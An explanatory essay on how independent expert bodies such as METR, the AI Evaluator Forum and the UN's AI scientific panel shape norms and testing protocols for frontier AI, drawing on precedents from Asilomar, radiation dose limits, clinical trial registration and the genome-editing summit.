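# How Independent Expert Bodies Shape Norms and Protocols for AI Risk

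## How experts without legal power can set rules

An independent expert body is a group whose members are chosen for their expertise. It controls the content of its own reports and is not run by the companies or governments it addresses. It cannot pass a law, fine a company or stop a product from going on sale, but it can shape what people in a field consider acceptable practice. Some current practice in artificial intelligence began that way. Most expert bodies working on AI risk focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them.

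They differ chiefly in what they produce:

- Assessment panels summarise existing research for decision-makers and do not recommend policies. The United Nations (2026) has one in its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity.
- Expert meetings gather researchers for a few days and end in a joint statement, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety do with scientists from China and the West.
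- Research nonprofits propose protocols. METR, which lives on donations and tests models for dangerous abilities, gave its aim in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* as building test procedures that a government, a company team or another outside group could equally well run.
- Drafting groups turn the general duties in a law into detailed commitments, at a government's request. Independent specialists whom the EU's AI Office appointed led the writing of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a kind of blueprint for complying with the EU's AI Act, as Fortune put it in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).
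- Professional forums write standards for their own trade. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

Government institutes do much of the same technical work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both study how to test models, and in July 2026 AISI reported that an international network of such institutes had finished its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. But their staff answer to a government. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", which an independent body could not commit to doing. Company associations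 also fall outside the definition. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (2025) are AI developers, and its report on third-party assessments is those companies' account of their own practices, although such a report can be accurate and useful.

Independence also comes in degrees, and a body that meets the plain definition can still have reasons to go easy on the companies it studies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets minimum terms for organisations that evaluate from inside a company: no frontier company may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings, and they must keep full editorial control. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman objects that the Forum's AEF-1 standard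 overlooks past consulting work, pending job offers and donors' stakes in AI companies. METR takes donations, but it depends on the companies it studies for model access and free usage.

If AI developers come to expect each other to have outsiders test powerful models before release, that shared expectation is a norm, whether or not any statute mentions it. A protocol is the written procedure for carrying it out, which specifies the tests, how many weeks before release they take place, who reads the results and who may block the release. A pledge or code that developers sign to commit to such testing is soft law, meaning written rules with no binding legal force of their own. The testing is third-party evaluation, in which an organisation outside the company examines a model or the company's practices.

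### From evidence to consequence

For an expert proposal to change what a company does, the relevant decision-makers must agree on the evidence, someone must write a rule, a developer or government must adopt it, someone must check compliance, and violators must face consequences.

Imagine a worry that chatbots could coach an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. A scientific panel reviews the studies and finds the worry well founded. A nonprofit words a rule: before release, the developer recruits volunteers with no training in biology, sets them all a harmless laboratory task, lets half of them use the model, and holds the model back if that half succeeds markedly more often. A developer, call it Larkspur, adopts the rule. An outside laboratory repeats the trial, and Larkspur's largest customers have said they will cancel their contracts if the company releases a model that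 failed. (Larkspur is invented, but the trial has a real counterpart. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, credit a researcher named Righetti with a similar idea. Righetti's point was that a model able to answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon, so a persuasive test has to measure the help directly.)

Without agreed evidence, Larkspur's own biologists can reply that a library gives the same help as the model, and the company can ignore the rule while looking reasonable. If the rule is vague, such as a duty to take biological risk seriously, every developer can comply just by saying that it does. If nobody adopts the rule, it remains a document on a nonprofit's website. If nobody checks compliance, Larkspur can run the trial with nine volunteers, on a version of the model it never intends to sell, and report a pass.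 If a breach has no consequences, Larkspur can release the model the same afternoon that the outside laboratory publishes an embarrassing result, and its competitors will learn that they can ignore the rule too. Customers, insurers, employees and journalists can all impose consequences other than fines.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge, which President Trump unveiled, that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The leading American developers had therefore adopted a rule. But NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the pledge signalled that there would be no government regulation for now, that evaluators had no uniform rules to follow, and that the companies they assessed held most of the power in the relationship.

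### Why experts come before the law

Governments rely on experts partly because law is slow. Many proposals for regulating AI start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, since more compute tends to bring more capability. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. The Biden administration's executive order imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶, and the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. Any such threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler, two researchers in the review, wanted thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. Parliaments do not legislate that quickly, and both the Act and the order left revisions to officials.

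Legislators also lack technical knowledge. Outside evaluators bring specialised expertise and can think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR. But their advantage over legislators is limited, and often consists of knowing more precisely what nobody can yet measure. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

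Statutes stop at national borders, and Scholefield and colleagues give the usual reasons why that matters for AI. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation between countries. Harm from a model is not confined to the country where it was built, and states that compete with one another may neglect safety. A testing standard, by contrast, needs no ratification, and a company in any country can adopt it as soon as it is published.

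Private experts have filled such a gap before. After a boiler explosion in 1865, German industry set up its own inspection bodies, the forerunners of today's TÜV. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* argues for having an AI equivalent in place before the first disaster. Critics of the voluntary approach say it can give companies an excuse to put off legislation.

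### Where the experts' authority comes from

The classic account of why governments defer to specialists is *Introduction* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas's opening essay for a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge needed for policy in that domain. Members need not share a discipline, and sharing one is not enough to make them an epistemic community. They share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a practical project that uses their skills.

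The process starts when politicians are uncertain about a problem such as the ozone layer, one of the cases in the special issue. Their rules of thumb for guessing a rival's intentions don't apply, and raw data would not help them. They need someone to interpret the physical or social process involved and explain the likely results of each course of action. Often they ask for this help only in a crisis, because institutions follow habit until something goes wrong. Whoever supplies the interpretation then helps define the state's interests, and if members of the network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis.

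Haas acknowledged that earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found only slight and passing influence. Politics tended to settle the question when the evidence was ambiguous and the experts had split into camps. One contributor, G. John Ikenberry, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and found that expert agreement was possible only on matters well away from the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on the idea had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Research of that kind gives little indication of how often expert networks fail.

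AI only partly fits the theory. There is plenty of uncertainty, and the UN's panel has warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. But experts agree only on some questions. They disagree about how likely or how near a loss of human control over AI is, and the first compute thresholds in the treaty proposals differ by a factor of up to ten thousand. If Haas was right that divided experts have less influence, a body that can establish where specialists agree will influence governments more than one that adds another opinion.

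### How a norm spreads

Haas was mostly concerned with the moment when a government listens. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how an expectation then spreads from a few advocates to nearly everyone. Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they treat the excuses people make as evidence that a norm exists. For example, the United States felt it had to explain why it kept land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain this if there were no norm against mines, so a norm can exist even while a powerful state is breaking it.

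In Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme, a norm first needs advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, resolved to protect the wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and expertise is one of the main things an organisation can offer them. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Haas's study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

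If enough governments adopt the norm, the process becomes what the two scholars call a cascade. The remaining states join faster, often with no campaign at home, because they want legitimacy abroad, want to belong, or have leaders who want to think well of themselves. In the final stage, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it out of habit. Professions play a large part in forming that habit, because training instils values along with technique.

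A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to spread to twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines had the support of 60 states by May 1997 and 124 by December. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it, and many norms never get that far. Temperance failed to, even though many of the same people campaigned for it as powerfully as they did for suffrage and against slavery.

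Clear, specific norms seem to do better than complex ones. Writing a norm into formal rules also helps, because the rules define what counts as a violation and how others will coordinate their disapproval and sanctions. Both findings are relevant to Larkspur.

The one-third figure is harder to apply to AI, since a third of the world's states is very different from a third of half a dozen frontier developers. The paper's idea of critical states, the ones without which a norm's purpose fails, is more useful. The land-mine ban spread even though the United States refused to join, but a norm against releasing a certain kind of model might not survive one leading developer's refusal, because a single release could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

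### Why good advice goes unused

Much sound expert work changes nothing. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that scientific information is more likely to affect action when it is credible, relevant (they say "salient") and legitimate at the same time. Information is credible if its users think it is scientifically and technically sound, relevant if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time, and legitimate if they think the process behind it is fair and takes their concerns into account. They had developed the idea in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), from cases that included American water management, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries.

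All three depend on who is judging. Most ministers cannot check a model evaluation themselves, so they go by who took part, which organisation stands behind the work and whether that organisation was right last time. Falling short on any one can undermine the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries began to question its assessment because so few of their own scientists were involved.

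Improving one quality often weakens another. Drafters who include company engineers learn which tests a developer can run, which makes their rule more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that the companies wrote it. Excluding the engineers makes the text look more independent, but it may then address a question no developer faces. Inviting more countries makes a process fairer, but it can also pull the agenda away from what any one audience needs, or make the science look politically negotiated. Speed involves a similar trade-off. The UN's panel must report to governments every year, while a climate assessment takes six or seven years, and *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that the longer cycle allows extensive review of drafts.

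Cash and colleagues do not say how much of each quality is enough. The thresholds vary by issue and over time, so the scheme is easier to apply after a failure than before one. Cash and colleagues do describe pursuing the qualities in turn as one way to ease the conflict between them. The organisers of the US National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups of affected people, who helped set the questions, and then gave the analysis to a narrower circle of experts.

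## Four precedents from biology, radiation protection and medicine

Biologists, radiation scientists and medical editors have all written rules that they had no legal power to impose. In 1975 a conference of biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. A private commission has advised on radiation protection since 1928. In 2004 a group of journal editors announced that they would publish clinical trials only if they had been registered in advance, and in 2015 an international summit declared that creating babies with edited genes would be irresponsible for the time being. The first three rules became common practice, though with large gaps. A researcher in China broke the fourth within three years. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether someone controlled something that the people addressed by the rule needed, such as a grant, a licence or publication in a leading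 journal.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might carry a tumour virus's genes out of the laboratory. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists worldwide to pause the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end.

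Participants at the Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels of containment. The lowest required the ordinary precautions of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, negative pressure and a shower on the way out. The organisers put even more weight on biological barriers, meaning host bacteria and DNA carriers unable to survive outside the laboratory.

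Each type of experiment then got a containment level. Random fragments of DNA from mammals and birds called for moderate-risk facilities and weakened hosts, because that DNA was more likely to hide viruses able to infect people. Fragments from cold-blooded animals generally needed only the low-risk level. Some experiments had to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues admitted that the risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted protection to start out stricter and then loosen, or tighten, as knowledge improved.

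The conference could not enforce its proposals. Berg and colleagues urged individual scientists to follow them until national bodies wrote codes of practice. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of academic biomedical research, issued its guidelines in June 1976. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's containment rules as their model. NIH made compliance a condition of its grants and had universities set up committees to review the work, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval and lost several research grants.

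The guidelines did not cover companies that took no NIH money. Bills in Congress to extend the rules to them failed in the late 1970s, and most firms said they would comply voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance in 1977.

NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as estimates of the danger fell. Berg wrote in 2004 that nobody had documented a public health hazard from recombinant DNA in the decades since the conference. That record is reassuring about the technology, but it is little evidence of whether the guidelines were needed, because it would look the same whether strict containment had prevented harm or the danger had been small all along. In 1975 hardly anyone knew whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the wild, or whether added DNA would help them do so. Berg and colleagues listed these as urgent questions, and noted that molecular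 biologists did not generally do the kind of experiment needed to answer them.

Critics have objected mainly to the conference's scope. The organisers limited it to biohazards, meaning accidental harm to laboratory workers, the public, animals and plants, and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, which some outsiders thought mattered more. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, a retrospective after 25 years, Russo calls the participants an "elite group" of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that by treating the issue as one of technical risk, the scientists had decided in advance which concerns counted and who was qualified to judge them.

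In Cash and colleagues' terms, the Asilomar proposals were credible and relevant but weak on legitimacy. But because the question was narrow, a few days of argument about laboratory safety produced a document specific enough for NIH to turn into working guidelines within 16 months. The same group probably could not have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering in that time.

### Radiation dose limits

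The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) grew out of a committee that a congress of radiologists set up in 1928. It is now a charity registered in England and Wales, with about 350 experts from some 40 countries. According to the commission's *Governance* page, the members of its main commission and standing committees are volunteers elected for four-year terms, and the main commission approves every report before publication. Between 2016 and 2020, 79% of its regular income came from voluntary contributions by interested organisations, and the rest came from royalties. ICRP accepts the contributions on the understanding that donors cannot influence its programme or its choice of members.

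Its system has three principles. An activity that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm (justification). Operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, given the state of technology and economic and social factors (optimisation, often called ALARA). No individual's total dose may exceed a fixed limit. Doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), which account for the energy the body absorbs, the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. People receive an average of about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources, which the limits exclude. The limits also do not apply to patients, because capping a patient's dose could interfere with diagnosis or treatment.

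ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* lists the main limits as 20 mSv a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 mSv a year for the public. Once a worker declares a pregnancy, the dose to the fetus should stay below about 1 mSv for the rest of the term. The table compares the commission's figures with those in European Union and United States law.

| | ICRP recommendation | EU directive | US rules in 2026 |
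|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, whole body | 20 mSv a year averaged over 5 years, never above 50 | 20 mSv in any year; up to 50 with permission if the 5-year average stays at 20 or below | 50 mSv a year |
| Workers, lens of the eye | 20 mSv a year averaged over 5 years, never above 50 | 20 mSv a year, or 100 over 5 years and never above 50 | 150 mSv a year |
| Public, whole body | 1 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year |
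| Doses as low as reasonably achievable | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the regulator has proposed dropping it |

No country has to follow the ICRP, which leaves regulation to national bodies. Its figures become law through other institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its safety standards heavily on them, and many governments work from those standards. European law draws on the ICRP more directly. When the European Commission (2012) proposed the current rules, it wrote that European law on radiation "has always followed" the ICRP's recommendations. An official group of experts had advised taking account of the latest full set, Publication 103 of 2007. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) requires member states to write the three principles and the dose limits into national law. National regulators can then take action against a hospital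 or power station that exceeds the worker limit, which the ICRP has no power to do.

The process is slow, even in countries that agree with the advice. In 2011, the ICRP recommended a lower dose limit for the lens of the eye, after evidence that cataracts form at smaller doses than specialists had thought. Japan's Radiation Council endorsed the change in 2018 and the regulations followed in 2021, according to reference material from the Ministry of the Environment (2013, later updated).

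The United States has been more selective. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) overhauled its rules in 1991, it largely adopted the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, along with a newer and lower limit for the public. The ICRP was then cutting its worker limit from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20, but the NRC chose not to follow. NRC staff recommended moving towards the lower limit in 2012, and the commissioners refused. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, describes this history and would go further by deleting the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

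President Trump had ordered the agency to reconsider that requirement in May 2025. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the requirement to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles an hour and also to go as slowly as they reasonably can, and cited electricity demand from artificial intelligence and data centres as a reason for urgency. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) also quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, who thinks the principle was fair but in practice pushed companies into ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that have protected workers. The NRC estimates that the change would save industry about $9.5 million a year. As recently as 2021, the agency had rejected petitions to drop the principle because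 it required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. The change could take effect early in 2027.

The average exposed worker's radiation dose fell from 1.8 mSv a year in the late 1990s to about 1.2 mSv in 2010–2014, according to estimates by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UN Information Service, 2022). Both averages are far below the 20 mSv limit, so the limit itself probably did not keep most workers' doses down. NEA's *Thirty-Second Annual Report of the ISOE Programme* (2025) attributes the steady fall in doses at nuclear power plants since the early 1990s to ALARA regulations, new technology, altered plant designs and better water chemistry, but its summary does not separate their effects.

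Nobody can directly measure how many cancers the limits have prevented. Around 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a slight increase from a low dose can't be detected among the cases that would have occurred anyway. The ICRP assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose with no safe threshold, and it acknowledges that its system rests partly on value judgements. Regulators have therefore enforced precise limits for decades without being able to observe the benefit at the doses most workers receive.

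### The journal editors and unregistered trials

A drug company can make a poor drug look good by running five trials and publishing only the two that went well. Registration guards against this by requiring the sponsor to enter each trial in a public database before the first patient joins, so outsiders can see that the other three exist and ask what happened to them. Researchers had called for registries for years, and the subject reached the newspapers in 2004, when the public learned of undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx).

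In September of that year the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a small group that included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*, announced a joint policy. From 1 July 2005 their journals would consider a new trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. The editors had no authority over drug companies or universities, but they decided what appeared in the journals that doctors read and academic careers depend on.

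Since 1997, US law had already required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the government had opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Between May and July 2004, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, NIH had registered 95% of the required trials it funded, but the pharmaceutical industry had registered only 66% of its own. That October, members of Congress introduced bills to make registration universal, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the bills did not pass, according to MDedge.

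ClinicalTrials.gov staff counted the registry's records before and after the editors' deadline and found that the total had grown by 73% in under five months (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*).

| Type of trial and who registered it | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of a treatment: US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
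| Trials of a treatment: industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials of a treatment: universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Observational studies, all sources | 2,128 | 3,359 |
| All records | 13,153 | 22,714 |

The Vioxx scandal might have pushed registrations up anyway, so a simple before-and-after count can mislead, but two details suggest that the editors' policy caused the rise. New registrations spiked in the weeks around 13 September, a date that mattered only because of the policy. Also, 45% of the treatment trials that industry added between the two dates were of a kind the law did not require companies to register, compared with 4% of those on file in May. Deborah Zarin, who ran the registry, also credited the public outcry, but said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the surge in registrations began only with the editors' announcement. By 2007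 the registry held more than 40,000 trials, according to Public Citizen.

Many of the entries were too vague or incomplete to be useful. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 records identified the treatment being tested only by a phrase like "investigational drug". Merck had corrected nearly all of them by October, but 11% of Pfizer's records and 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's still had such entries. Recording the outcome a trial is designed to measure matters even more, because a company that leaves it blank can choose a flattering one later. Industry left that field empty in 24% of the records it added over the summer. Of the entries that the ten largest drug companies did make for mid- and late-stage trials, only 31% specified both what they would measure and when. Zarin and colleagues could not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knew how many trials were under way worldwide.

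Later researchers checked compliance by starting with published articles instead. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, looked for the registrations of 323 trials published in leading general and specialist journals in 2008. They found none for 28%. Fewer than half of the trials had registered a clearly stated main outcome before the trial ended, and in 31% of these the published outcome differed from the registered one. Some editors were evidently publishing trials that the policy should have excluded, and some authors were changing their registered outcomes without anyone stopping them.

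In 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which widened the duty to register trials, added a duty to post results, usually within a year of a trial's end, and set fines of up to $10,000 a day. But fines do little if the regulator never imposes them. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%, and the regulator had yet to fine anybody.

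### The genome-editing summit

The Asilomar organisers had set aside human genetic modification, but it became an issue again forty years later, after a tool called CRISPR made it cheap to change a chosen gene. Changes to an embryo are heritable, meaning the resulting person can pass them on to descendants. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, China and Britain held a summit in Washington on whether anyone should make such changes. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, chaired the committee that planned it.

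*On Human Gene Editing: International Summit Statement* (2015) supported laboratory research, including research on embryos, as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. It called any clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. It also recommended regulatory oversight of any eventual use and a continuing international forum on the subject.

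The academies could not cut off a laboratory's funding or close a clinic, and no agency required compliance with their statement, whereas NIH had required compliance with the Asilomar proposals. Enforcement depended on each country's existing rules. A 2003 Chinese health ministry rule prohibited using genetically altered embryos for reproduction, but it carried no criminal penalty.

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. He tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing the virus to his child, so the twins gained little in return for the risk. Provincial investigators reported in January 2019 that He had raised his own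 money, evaded oversight and forged an ethics approval. A few American scientists had known of the plan beforehand, and some had tried to talk him out of it, but none of them warned the public.

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the work as irresponsible. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. An amendment to China's criminal law made implanting edited embryos a crime from March 2021, by which time a third child had been born.

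The three births are almost the only measurable outcome. Nobody knows how many scientists considered similar work and held back, or whether the statement influenced them, since many countries had independently outlawed the practice. Other scientists treated He Jiankui as a rule-breaker, which suggests that a norm existed in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. But the norm was meant to prevent the first birth, so its failure mattered more than a single unregistered drug trial would.

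### What each rule relied on

| Rule | Control point | When it could stop someone | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA containment | Research funding (NIH) | Before and during the work | Laboratories that took no NIH money |
| Radiation dose limits | National regulators | Throughout a licensed activity | Operators in countries that declined a limit |
| Trial registration | Publication | After the trial, at submission | Sponsors with no need of those journals, or with lenient editors |
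| Limits on heritable genome editing | None of its own | Only where local law applied | Anyone able to evade local oversight |

The timing of a control seems to matter as much as its strength. The editors could act only when a finished trial reached them, but many sponsors complied in advance because they intended to publish and knew about the threat. The same threat would have come too late in He Jiankui's case. He entered his trial in a Chinese registry in November 2018, after the twins' birth, and no journal published the results, but neither fact could undo the experiment. A funding condition might not have stopped him either, because he had found his own money. If the act itself causes the harm, the control has to apply before the act, including to people who need neither grants nor prestige.

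Strong controls also had a drawback for the experts, because whoever held the control could change the rule. NIH loosened the containment levels, as the Asilomar participants had hoped would happen when the evidence allowed. The NRC kept the ICRP's limit for the public, rejected its limit for workers and now proposes to abandon the optimisation principle, and the ICRP can only argue against this.

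People remember these four cases partly because of how they ended, so three partial successes and one failure do not show how often expert rules succeed. A fair estimate would need a list of such rules chosen without regard to outcome, including the many statements that people ignored and forgot.

The cases also differ in too many other ways for the control point to explain everything. The genome-editing statement lacked a control point, but it was also vague. Nobody had defined broad societal consensus or said who would announce it, whereas an inspector can check a dose of 20 mSv and an editor can check a registration date. Public pressure and the difficulty of complying varied too. Filling in a web form takes little effort, and a hospital can often reduce doses with shielding it already owns. Of the four cases, trial registration provides the best evidence that a control point matters,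 because the editors' deadline arrived in the summer of 2005 while the registry, the law and the sponsors stayed much the same. Even that count recorded only how many sponsors filled in the form, and patients benefited only if the sponsors then reported what they had promised to measure.

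## Scientific panels that assess the evidence

The biologists at Asilomar and the radiation scientists of the ICRP both judged the evidence and wrote the rules. In climate policy, and more recently in AI, governments have separated the two jobs, so that an assessment panel reports what the research shows and others decide what to do about it. The model for this arrangement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Two bodies now do similar work on AI. The International AI Safety Report first came out in January 2025, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. They have given governments common terms and a shared description of the risks, but their documented effects so far are mostly citations and places on agendas rather than changes in what governments or companies do.

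### From mandate to publication

An assessment starts with a mandate, in which governments set out what the experts should and should not study. The IPCC's mandate covers the science of climate change, its social and economic effects, and possible responses. The UN's AI panel may assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but only outside the military domain.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC chooses experts and reaches its findings. Governments and organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau of experts selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes, disciplines and institutions. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. They meet repeatedly and try to agree on findings through argument rather than by voting. Where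 they can't agree, they state their uncertainty in set phrases that stand for ranges of probability, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. Outside experts review the drafts in several rounds.

Governments approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line before publication, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence. This is laborious, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dispute it later in climate negotiations. Bommasani, quoting earlier research, writes that this gives the summary a "perceived binding force".

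Governments also control the IPCC's budget and timetable, and can delay both. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), they agreed on a budget for 2027 only on 4 December 2026, after months of deadlock, and again postponed deciding when the next main reports will appear. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, arguing that haste would harm scientific rigour and narrow participation.

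Both AI bodies publish without government approval. The International AI Safety Report originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility for the text. A team of more than 30 writers produced the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so a government's nominee could object to a sentence but not remove it.

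The writers may also use work that has not been peer reviewed. Bommasani notes that they judge a source by its originality, its impact and its openness about methods and limitations. This lets them draw on recent research, but readers have to trust the writers' judgement more than they would in a field with settled rules for grading evidence, such as public health.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
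|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | United Nations, 1988 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Experts | Authors whom a bureau selects from nominations | Over 100, including advisers whom governments nominate | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
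| Who settles the text | Authors, but governments approve the summary line by line | The writing team, under the chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Pace | Six to seven years per cycle | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Annual reports, with briefs in between |
| Secretariat | Its own, under the UN | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute | UN staff, coordinated by its digital technology office |

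### How the UN Panel began

An earlier UN advisory body on AI had recommended a scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that member states adopted the resolution by consensus, but they had argued about how much say to give themselves. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, has described the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted governments to have a channel for guiding the panel and a larger part in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance from the panel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel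 would settle its own rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules.

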